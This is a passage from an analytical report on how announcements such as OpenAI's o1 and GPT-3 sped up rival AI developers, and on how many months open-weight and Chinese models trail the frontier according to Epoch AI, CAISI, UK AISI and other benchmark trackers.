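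The team turned each tree into a single long solution that included some of the wrong steps, and GPT-4o smoothed the prose. After fine-tuning on the resulting 327 examples, the model scored 47.0% on 500 problems from MATH, compared with 38.6% after fine-tuning on 327 direct solutions from the same trees. A second version of the model gained 8.0 points in the same comparison, so the effect is probably real, but it was small compared with the remaining gap to o1-preview, which scored 85.5% on MATH. Qin and colleagues still believed they had decoded the most crucial component of o1, though they admitted that they lacked the evidence to verify their ideas about how its long reasoning works.

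In November the team reported a much simpler method, distillation from OpenAI's own models, in *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024). Since o1-mini showed only a summary of its reasoning, the team prompted it to expand the summary into a long chain of thought. They then fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the results, without trees or reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini.

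A lead of one question in 30 could easily be luck, so "about level with o1-preview" is a fairer description than "better". The student was still eight questions behind its teacher. *Scaling of Search and Learning* makes the same point. The Shanghai team was also cautious, subtitling its paper "Big Progress or Bitter Lesson?" It warned that the teacher's ability caps what distillation can achieve, and that a field that relied on copying might stop working out how such models are made. It also suspected that other groups were distilling o1 without saying so, and proposed a 100-point checklist of yes-or-no questions about how openly each project had described its data and methods.

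The two reports are hard to compare directly, because the second used a model ten times the size of the one in the first. Still, about ten weeks after the announcement, the team had matched o1-preview on one exam by training on the outputs of a released model. Its earlier attempt to work out the method itself had made much less progress, even with o1-mini judging every step.

### The dispute over R1's independence

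After DeepSeek released R1, Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, congratulated the company and said it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune, in *Reliable 'reasoning' AI agents may be just around the corner*, that OpenAI also alleged DeepSeek had used o1's outputs in breach of OpenAI's terms. The two statements are compatible, since a company can work out a training method for itself and also train on a competitor's text.

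DeepSeek answered the accusation when *Nature*'s referees reviewed its paper. According to Scientific American, it said R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model may have learned from OpenAI models indirectly, because some web pages in its training data contained many answers they had written. The company says it did not add this material intentionally.

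The training recipe partly supports that answer. R1-Zero's reward came from programs that checked answers, and R1's first reasoning examples came from R1-Zero, so neither step needed o1. The web pages are also an unlikely source of o1's method. OpenAI kept the raw reasoning hidden, and o1-preview had been out for only about three months when DeepSeek released V3, so most OpenAI text on the web would have come from older models. But those older answers could still have made V3 better at mathematics, and the Shanghai team had shown that hiding the reasoning does not stop someone who asks for an expanded summary. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check.

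DeepSeek's best evidence is an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 was public. Reinforcement learning brought that model to 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 7.9%. Text from o1 cannot have contaminated the base model, so the gain must have another source. The experiment shows that the method works without o1's outputs, but R1 scored 79.8%, and how much of that ability came from the method alone remains open. The result also contrasts with the team's report that its first 7-billion-parameter model made no progress. Alibaba's model may have done better because it specialised in mathematics.

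A sentence in the *Nature* supplement could mean that DeepSeek ran this experiment before o1's launch. That would show DeepSeek using the core method without the announcement. The sentence more likely means that only the base model was older, because the stated purpose was to keep o1's reasoning out of that model's training data. DeepSeek also tested the result on AIME 2025, an exam held in February 2025, so at least some of the work came after R1's release.

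The 32-billion-parameter model that gave DeepSeek some of its first large gains seems to have been Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which came out a week after o1. If so, at least some of the experiments that convinced the team came after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek had the algorithm in February 2024 and a good reasoning model by 20 November, but the published record does not show how much progress it made between those dates.

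Two outside experts found DeepSeek's answer credible. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees and an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But he said other groups' replications suggested its recipe was good enough not to need them. That shows R1 could have been made without OpenAI's outputs, but not that it was.

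Even if DeepSeek's account is right in every detail, it leaves out existence knowledge, which cannot show up in a list of training data.

### What followers thought they gained

*DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates a summary of a discussion that the Chinese investment firm Shixiang held on 26 January 2025, six days after R1's release. Dozens of AI researchers, investors and industry insiders attended. The summary does not attach names to the remarks, and the participants appear to have been commenting on DeepSeek from outside, but it is a rare record of people in the Chinese industry discussing what a follower gets from a leader.

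They thought a follower needs about a tenth of the computing power. A leader has to train many models to find out which direction works, and a follower skips most of that training. A follower also knows what it is aiming for and can measure its progress against results that someone else has already achieved. One remark was that the path from o1 to R1 was not clear or easy, but "at least we can see what the finish line looks like". DeepSeek used AIME as its main test during early development, and AIME was also one of OpenAI's headline results for o1. The exam is a natural choice in any case, because a program can check its numerical answers.

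The participants offered no calculation for the factor of ten. If it is right, then in the earlier invented example, where the cost of a capability halves every five months, a tenfold saving would let a developer with a fixed budget reach the capability over 16 months sooner. That would overstate how much an announcement speeds up followers, though, because part of the saving comes from better chips and published methods, which would reach them without the announcement.

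Participants in the discussion also said that reasoning models are easier to catch up with than large general models because the underlying architecture barely changes, an explanation that has little to do with announcements. They said R1's task "was not particularly difficult". But they credited OpenAI with proposing reasoning in o1, described China as still replicating technical solutions, and expected the next gap between companies to depend on who proposes the next such idea. They seem to have valued the choice of direction more than any particular technique.

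### How far to trust these accounts

The followers' accounts are most reliable on whether their methods work. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its algorithm in detail. Within days, Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to rebuild what DeepSeek had not released, including the training data. Meyer quotes Tunstall, a Hugging Face researcher, as saying that people had applied the algorithm to a range of models and "it actually works". If DeepSeek's account of its main method had been false, outsiders would probably have found out quickly. Moonshot's paper is also detailed, but outsiders could test less of it because it came without the model's weights.

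Claims about what a developer did *not* use deserve less trust. A developer that admits to distillation could face legal trouble and make its achievement look smaller, and an outsider who has the finished model but not its training data can rarely rule distillation out. OpenAI's accusation also deserves less trust, because it made a competitor's success look borrowed. Meyer's article reports the accusation without any evidence for it.

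Statements against the speaker's interests are more informative. Chen had an obvious reason not to praise a competitor's originality, although his wording also reminded readers that OpenAI had got there first. Participants in the Shixiang discussion had reason to talk up Chinese innovation, and some did, but they also credited OpenAI with setting the direction and said that followers avoid the cost of finding it. Together, these remarks make it likely that OpenAI's success helped its followers choose what to work on, and that DeepSeek worked out much of the method itself.

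None of these accounts reveals when DeepSeek decided to devote its largest model and a big share of its chips to reasoning, or what it would have done if OpenAI had kept o1 secret. That decision is the step an announcement is most likely to change, and there is no reason for a paper about training methods to include it.

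## How much earlier GPT-3's followers moved because of the announcement

Ben Cottier is one of the few people to have made a numerical estimate of what GPT-3's followers would have done without the announcement. His study came out in the winter of 2022 to 2023, and the field has changed a great deal since then.

For each of the nine models he studied, he recorded the training compute, cost, team size and publication history in a database. According to Rethink Priorities, the work took about 500 hours, and he consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

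DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, 7 months after GPT-3's publication in May 2020, and Meta had its replication, OPT-175B, after 23 months. Cottier also estimated that Google took 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. He thought that OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would make DeepMind's lag 14 months instead of 7. To estimate the speed-up from these lags, he first asked when an informed person in early 2020 would have expected a model like GPT-3 to appear.

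### How surprising GPT-3 was

His main measure was training compute, which had grown roughly exponentially for years. He extended the trend among systems older than GPT-3 until it reached GPT-3's level, about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If a typical system in May 2020 used *C*₀ operations, GPT-3 used *C*, and compute grows by a factor of 10^*g* a year, the trend reaches GPT-3's level 12 × log₁₀(*C*/*C*₀)/*g* months after May 2020.

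For language models, *g* was 0.8, or a little over sixfold growth a year, and the trend reached GPT-3's level 17 months after OpenAI published it. Working backwards, GPT-3 used about 14 times as much compute as a typical language model of its date. Other choices of data gave very different answers:

| Systems in the trend | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning era | 17 | 40% |
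| Language models, recent large-scale era only | 9 | 20% |
| All AI systems, whole deep-learning era | 33 | 20% |
| All AI systems, recent large-scale era only | 75 | 10% |
| Only the largest systems | 22 | 10% |

The weighted average is 25 months. Cottier recognized that this was probably too late, because it describes the average notable system, and an expert would also have considered the most ambitious ones. Language models that used ten times as much compute as the trend were common. Google's chatbot Meena, for example, used about 1.1 × 10²³ operations in January 2020, when the trend was at about 10²². The trend rose by 0.8 powers of ten a year, so a system ten times above it arrives 15 months early. On that basis, the field should have expected GPT-3 to appear only 2 months later than it did.

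He took his remaining estimate from a researcher at an AI safety lab, who thought that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs towards large models about a year earlier than they would otherwise have gone. He combined the three like this:

| Basis of the estimate | Months after May 2020 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute trends | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Upper range of the language-model trend | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
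| One researcher's remark | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Combined | | | 10.9 |

GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. Cottier attributed this to OpenAI's willingness to spend more on compute than its competitors.

### From surprise to speed-up

GPT-3 came 11 months before the rough date by which the trend suggested somebody would have built such a model. Its announcement did not necessarily speed up rivals by 11 months, because DeepMind or Google might have ignored it or might already have been building their own. Cottier therefore started from 11 months and adjusted that figure based on what insiders told him.

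Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, said that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This is the best testimony in the study because Irving worked at DeepMind at the time. It is evidence that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's work, but the project had already started and would have produced something without GPT-3.

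Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. She thought somebody would inevitably have reached the same scale and that Google had the resources to do it first, but she was unsure whether Google would have made it a priority.

Cottier lowered his estimate because of Turc's view, and because the compute trends didn't fully capture developers' growing interest in large language models since 2018. His best guess, based on intuition, was that knowing of GPT-3 sped up both DeepMind and Google by six months. He widened the 90% interval to 1 to 18 months because he knew almost nothing about either company's plans in 2020.

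If he was right, then without the announcement DeepMind would have finished a model like Gopher in about June 2021 instead of December 2020, and its lag would have been 13 months instead of 7. At the ends of his interval, it would have finished in January 2021 or June 2022. The observed lag is consistent with all three dates.

Cottier said he could not tell whether the push came from insider knowledge, the published paper or the publicity that followed. Irving did not specify which of these he meant by "GPT-3". He had left OpenAI in the month that Cottier estimates GPT-3 finished training, so he may have known more than the public did. If private knowledge was the main cause, the six-month figure overstates the public announcement's effect.

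### Conviction at the top, money and skill further down

The large laboratories could have concluded before GPT-3 that scaling up language models would work. In January 2020 OpenAI published its scaling laws, formulas for how a language model's prediction error falls as its size, training data and compute increase. Cottier thought that a developer with a model the size of GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, GPT-2, could plausibly have read that paper and built a model like GPT-3 by May. Google had already used about a third of GPT-3's compute to train Meena.

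Google was not convinced that more scale would be worth the cost. The scaling laws predicted that larger models would have lower prediction error, but it was not obvious that lower error was worth millions of dollars. GPT-3 showed that lower error came with useful abilities. The researcher at the AI safety lab recalled that other groups were training larger models every few months and getting better results, but that not everyone saw scale as the main reason for the improvement.

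DeepMind had been paying more attention to scale than Google, and it moved faster. Cottier (2022) concluded in *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* that paying attention to information matters as much for the spread of AI as publishing it. That may be the study's most useful idea for thinking about warnings, since a warning can direct attention even when it contains no new information.

The main obstacle for smaller groups was compute, followed by a shortage of engineers who knew how to train very large models. Rethink Priorities estimates that the computing for GPT-3 cost $12 million for the final training run and $49 million including trial runs. The equivalent figures for Meta's OPT-175B, two years later, were $1.7 million and $6 million, lower mainly because newer chips did more work for the same price. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, never got enough chips to match GPT-3's 175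 billion parameters. It finished a 20-billion-parameter model in early 2022 with computing power donated by a cloud company. Its main contributor put the chance that the team had the skills to train a model of GPT-3's size at 40–50%, which Cottier thought was overconfident.

Published code and settings helped these groups a little. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had released GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner and Meta two weeks sooner. He was 90% confident that the delayed release of such code sped up the top developers by no more than a month. This suggests that the same announcement can speed up a rich laboratory that doubts the goal by half a year, but make little difference to a poor one that already believes in it.

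### Attention came seven weeks after the paper

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 with no blog post, and its staff had written it to avoid hype. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July, then jumped, and peaked in the week of 19 July. Between the paper's release and the jump in searches, OpenAI let some outsiders use the model through an online service, and they began posting about what it could do. A count by the researcher Toby Shevlane, cited by Cottier, shows tweets about GPT-3 rising from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The most popular ones showed the model writing working software.

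The paper had already reported the model's size and scores, but most people started paying attention when they could see it do something. Search traffic measures public interest, though, and specialists at DeepMind and Google surely read the paper in May. Cottier was very uncertain whether the hype influenced any leading developer's decisions, but he still ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the things that sped up its followers, ahead of donated compute and free software tools.

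Google search data also show that GPT-3 made up a larger share of searches in China than in any other country. The share in the United States was 11% of China's. Google is blocked in China, so the few people who use it there are probably more technical than average, which exaggerates the difference. The data still suggest that people in China noticed GPT-3 without having to be told about it.

OpenAI had also delayed the paper. A staff member told Shevlane that this was partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards more general AI, but that the delay was only "months". Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published four months earlier, and that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. He thought both delays probably slowed other developers significantly, but did not estimate by how much.

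### How far to trust the six months

Cottier's estimate of 11 months depends heavily on his weights, since the three figures he combined range from 2 to 25 months. Weighting them equally would give 13 months. The 75-month reading is implausible, because it implies that nobody would have reached GPT-3's compute until late 2026, although Google had used a third as much in January 2020. Cottier left that reading out when he calculated the spread of his estimates, but kept it in the average. Leaving it out of both would lower his estimate to about 9 months.

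His interval of 5 to 17 months is too narrow. He set 90% bounds ten months on either side of each estimate, but ten months was the standard deviation of his trend readings. If errors follow a bell curve, one standard deviation on either side covers only about 68% of cases, and covering 90% takes about 16 months. If the errors are also independent, the corrected combined interval runs from about 1 to 21 months.

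Cottier acknowledged that the errors are not independent. The upper-range estimate is in effect the 17-month reading moved forward by 15 months, so any mistake in the language-model trend affects both figures. If the two compute-based estimates always erred together, the interval would stretch from about −3 to 24 months, where a negative value means GPT-3 came later than expected. The data are therefore compatible with GPT-3 arriving anywhere from about when expected to two years early.

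Cottier used the researcher's remark to measure surprise, although it was a claim about how far GPT-3 had moved other labs, which is the speed-up itself. He then used it again as evidence for the speed-up, though he noted that it had only a small weight in the earlier figure.

Cottier also used the six-month figure both for how much the announcement sped up DeepMind and for a different quantity. Rethink Priorities gives it as how long it would have taken any other developer to discover a model like GPT-3, or the scaling laws behind it, if OpenAI had not published. Counted from May 2020, that would put the discovery in about November, a month before DeepMind finished Gopher with the encouragement of GPT-3's success. But if the announcement sped DeepMind up by six months, no known developer was likely to have had such a model by November without it. The speed-up reading makes better sense,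 because that is what the testimony is about.

He had another argument that GPT-3's followers were not about to build a similar model anyway. No developer publicly announced one until the South Korean company Naver did a year later, although a year is more than enough time to build one. This is decent evidence, but a developer can have a model without announcing it, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year.

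In replies to readers, Cottier later wrote that he would probably no longer class OPT-175B as a successful replication. In that case, 23 months is a minimum for the replication lag. He also guessed that if his language-model cases did not generalise as he had assumed, the probabilities he gave for his broader claims would shift by 20 percentage points on average.

One reader asked why image generators had spread so much faster. Small companies matched OpenAI's DALL-E 2 with systems such as Stable Diffusion. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion needed about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and ran on chips up to six times as efficient, which would have made it about 36 times cheaper to train. His lag estimates therefore apply specifically to an expensive kind of model. The estimate of the speed-up relies on evidence from two followers and a handful of witnesses, so it can't be much more precise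 than "some months, probably less than a year and a half".

### What has changed since 2022

The main thing Google and DeepMind learned from GPT-3 was that large language models are worth building, and leading developers now already believe that. The near-simultaneous results of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the UK AI Security Institute's tests are consistent with this. A rival already pursuing a capability has much less to gain from hearing that someone has reached it than Google had in 2020.

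In 2024, o1 may have opened a new direction, reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, as GPT-3 had with scale. By then followers could act faster. The Shanghai team began work on the day of OpenAI's announcement, with no seven-week lull. Money was also less of an obstacle. DeepSeek disclosed in 2025 that turning a base model into R1 cost $294,000, about a fortieth of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final training run, although a follower needs a strong base model first.

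Such base models have become much easier to get. In November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. Since January 2025 anyone has been able to download R1. But the leaders now publish less about their methods, as Cottier predicted with 70% confidence. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's architecture and training settings, while OpenAI described o1's training in a few sentences. The fact that a capability exists is therefore a larger share of what followers learn from an announcement, and they have more to work out.

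Nobody seems to have published an estimate like Cottier's for o1 or any later announcement. His method would be hard to reuse. GPT-3 stood out for its compute, and he had years of compute data from which to extend a trend, but there is no comparable trend for o1's training method, which is what set it apart. AIME scores might supply a trend, but the handful from before o1 would be weak evidence of when someone else would have made so large a jump. Cottier could also ask Irving what GPT-3 had changed inside DeepMind, but no one at DeepSeek or Moonshot appears to have publicly answered that question about o1. Participants in the Shixiang discussion came closest, but they guessed how much computing power a follower saves, not how much time.

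## How far behind followers stand on benchmarks

The lag is easier to estimate than the speed-up, and several organisations estimate it regularly. They compare dozens or hundreds of models on a common scale, so their results don't depend on a few famous cases. Recent estimates range from about 2 months to about 8, and estimates for the same model can differ by that much.

### Turning scores into months

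The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to find the first leading model that scored at least as high. If the follower scores *S* on date *D*, and a leading model first reached *S* on date *T*, the lag is *D* − *T*.

One example is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into an "Intelligence Index", gave it 51 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a tracker, applies the look-back rule to that index. The first closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) to reach 51 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months.

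On the same index, the best closed model in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't predict when an open model will reach 60, because that depends on how fast followers improve from now on. Suppose a leader has gained 3 points a month and stands at 60, and a follower stands at 51. The leader scored 51 three months ago, so the lag is 3 months. If the follower also gains 3 points a month, it will reach 60 in 3 months, but if it gains 1.5 points a month, it will take 6.

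A sudden jump by the leader widens the difference between the look-back lag and the time the follower needs to catch up. The day after the jump, the look-back lag is only one day longer, because neither the follower's score nor the date on which the leader first reached it has changed. But the follower may need many more months to catch up. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made jumps of this kind in their ability to carry out computer attacks in April 2026, so look-back lags from that summer cannot show how long open models will take to match them.

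The result also depends on when the lag is measured. A follower's lag is shortest when it releases a new model, then grows by a day every day until it releases a better one. The tracker measures lags only on the release dates of record-setting open models, so it records them at their shortest. If no developer had released a better open model by 16 August, the 3.4-month lag would have grown to 5.4 months.

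### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by averaging over every day in a period. It uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on it and GPT-5.5 158.2.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch measured how long it had been since the world's best model was no better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

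The four-month estimate uses a generous definition of "no better". ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch draws new samples from its benchmark results, recalculates every model's score, and repeats this many times. An open model counts as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the repetitions, so a model that is probably behind can still count as level. When Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

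Even six months may be too low, since Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was already five months old. Going by best estimates, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release.

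An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, put the average ECI gap since January 2023 at around 7 points and the lag at about 3 months. That period includes the 16 months Meta took to match GPT-4, so individual lags can be much longer than the average. Epoch describes the new gap as slightly larger, but the one-month change in lag is smaller than the two-month difference that Epoch's choice of rule makes, so I would not read a trend into it.

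 Its later estimates cover narrower skills, and they are longer:

| Published by Epoch AI | Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| September 2026 | reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | the cyber version of ECI | 6–7 months |

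The last two come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. The cyber figure is for a single model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matched the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

### What government testers found

The US government's testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a spring evaluation, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April, about 8 months behind the frontier.

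CAISI used a statistical method from school exams, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has a capability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)). CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five fields. On its capability scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

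In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly 2 months old. But on CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was 8 months old.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. This implies a shorter lag of about 6 months overall and 4 months on cyber.

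The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two models that summer. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on these tasks at all four difficulty levels.

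The longer figure comes from the 32-step simulated network attack that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and because a model may stall either when it can't get past a particular defence or when it loses track of a long plan. AISI also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models, because it did not tune the tests to get the best performance from those models.

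Put side by side, the estimates for the two models look like this:

| Basis of comparison | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own claims | 2 months or less (coding) | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| CAISI, cyber | about 4 months | – |
| CAISI, overall | about 6 months | about 8 months |
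| AISI, simulated network attack | just under 7 months | at least 7 months |

On cyber, AISI and CAISI used different tasks and both matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which makes the 4-month gap fairly credible for that kind of test. The ranking of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models is less stable, since DeepSeek's looks closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index but Z.ai's looks closer in both governments' tests.

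In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested a newer open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly worse than the most recent frontier models, both at writing exploits and in the simulated network attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on the exploit benchmark, and that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2. A wide margin in points doesn't necessarily mean a long lag, since the leaders may have gained those points only weeks before.

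### Public and private tests

Because anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, they may end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer may train on very similar tasks to raise its score. Private benchmarks make both harder. Epoch warns that its averages may therefore understate the gap, since open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests.

In an informal comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show a similar pattern. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

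| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
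| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 78 | 60 | 44 |

DeepSeek's model is within 5 points of Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and 14 to 17 points behind on the last three. Some of the difference that seems to come from keeping tests private is due to their difficulty. The computer-security test is public, yet its gap is about as wide as those on the private tests. The easier tests also leave little room for a gap, as MMLU did between Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

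The stronger evidence for training towards public tests comes from two tests of the same broad skill, coding. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 about 4 points below Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 18 points below it on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6. PortBench is also harder, so even this comparison does not show whether training towards public tests caused the larger gap.

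Private tests can also underrate open models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and run an open model through another company, whose setup may be slightly faulty. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. It also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

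### Models held back, and models that aren't Chinese

All these lags start from release dates, so they miss any time a leader held its model back. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. They suppose for the sake of argument that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, in which case it took 114 days to release Fable 5.

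Followers also delay releasing their models. If the leader waits *h*₁ months before release and the follower waits *h*₂, the true lag is the observed lag plus *h*₁ − *h*₂. For example, an observed lag of 4 months becomes 7 if the leader waited 4 months and the follower 1. Safety testing tends to make the leader's wait longer, so release dates probably make followers look closer than they are.

Most of the averages also compare open models with closed ones, while a government considering a warning to China wants to compare Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons were nearly the same in spring 2026, because the strongest open model on Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6, was Chinese. They differed more in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 was among the leading open models. Chinese companies also keep the weights of some models private. At the end of March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which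 customers could use only over the internet, scored 149.1 on ECI, compared with 148.2 for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. The difference is well within the margin of error, but a state could have a stronger model that no outsider has tested. CAISI compares Chinese and American models directly, and in its spring evaluation the American lead was roughly 8 months.

### Percentage gaps and changing tests

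According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of Bloomberg, put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at 3% in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. The 3% figure compares scores on LiveBench, a public ranking, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's best model had 83.4.

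A small difference in score can take a long time to make up. In April, Kimi K2.6's ECI score was only 4% below GPT-5.5's, but the model was at least five months behind the frontier. Eleven days after Bloomberg Intelligence published its 3% gap, Epoch put the lag on cyber at 6 to 7 months. Both figures can be right, partly for the same reason and partly because a general ranking may miss a weakness in one skill. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

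Comparing scores from different dates can also mislead. In June 2026 the best open model on the Artificial Analysis index, which was Chinese, had 51 points and the leader had 60. In November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Read as one series, these figures suggest that the Chinese score fell and the gap doubled from 9 points to 18.

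But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the new ones, including a test of how often a model makes things up. A newer model can therefore score lower than an older one did without being worse. Part of the widening may still be real, because American models had improved too and Chinese developers were facing tighter limits on chips and on copying from closed models. Scores for the same models on both versions of the index would show how much.

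### Whether followers are getting faster

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. They divide the field's history into early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era on tests typical of that era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era.

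The 8.5 months is longer than the 130 days DeepSeek took to reach o1's level in mathematics because the tests for the reasoning era also covered other subjects. On the combined score, R1 was still 12 points behind when it came out. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025.

Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which model is used to start each one. Cloutier and colleagues also measured from GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests. GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass it, and a fall from 8.5 months to 6 is well short of a halving. Followers that match the first model of an era may still trail the frontier, because the leaders keep releasing new models. The company's own staff still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their combined tests.

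Other evidence on the trend is mixed. The cyber lag AISI measured shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on other organisations' data, also describes a gap that had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Epoch's general average lag lengthened slightly. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked near 10 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 reached the level of Claude 3 Opus, and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The safest reading is that the best open models were usually between a few months and about nine months behind, with no steady trend across tests.

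### Why an average lag can't reveal the speed-up

Averaging over more models measures the lag more precisely, but it does nothing to show when followers would have arrived without the announcements.

A change in the average lag doesn't show what caused it either. AISI's cyber lag could have shortened because followers reacted faster to news, but cheaper computation, better published methods or training on closed models' outputs would also have shortened it.

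Average lags also mix rare surprises with ordinary upgrades. When OpenAI followed GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, rivals learned little about what was possible, since everyone expected the next model to be better. If one advance in ten were a surprise, like o1, and news of it helped followers catch up 6 months sooner, the average lag would fall by only 0.6 months, which is less than the difference between Epoch's two rules for catching up.

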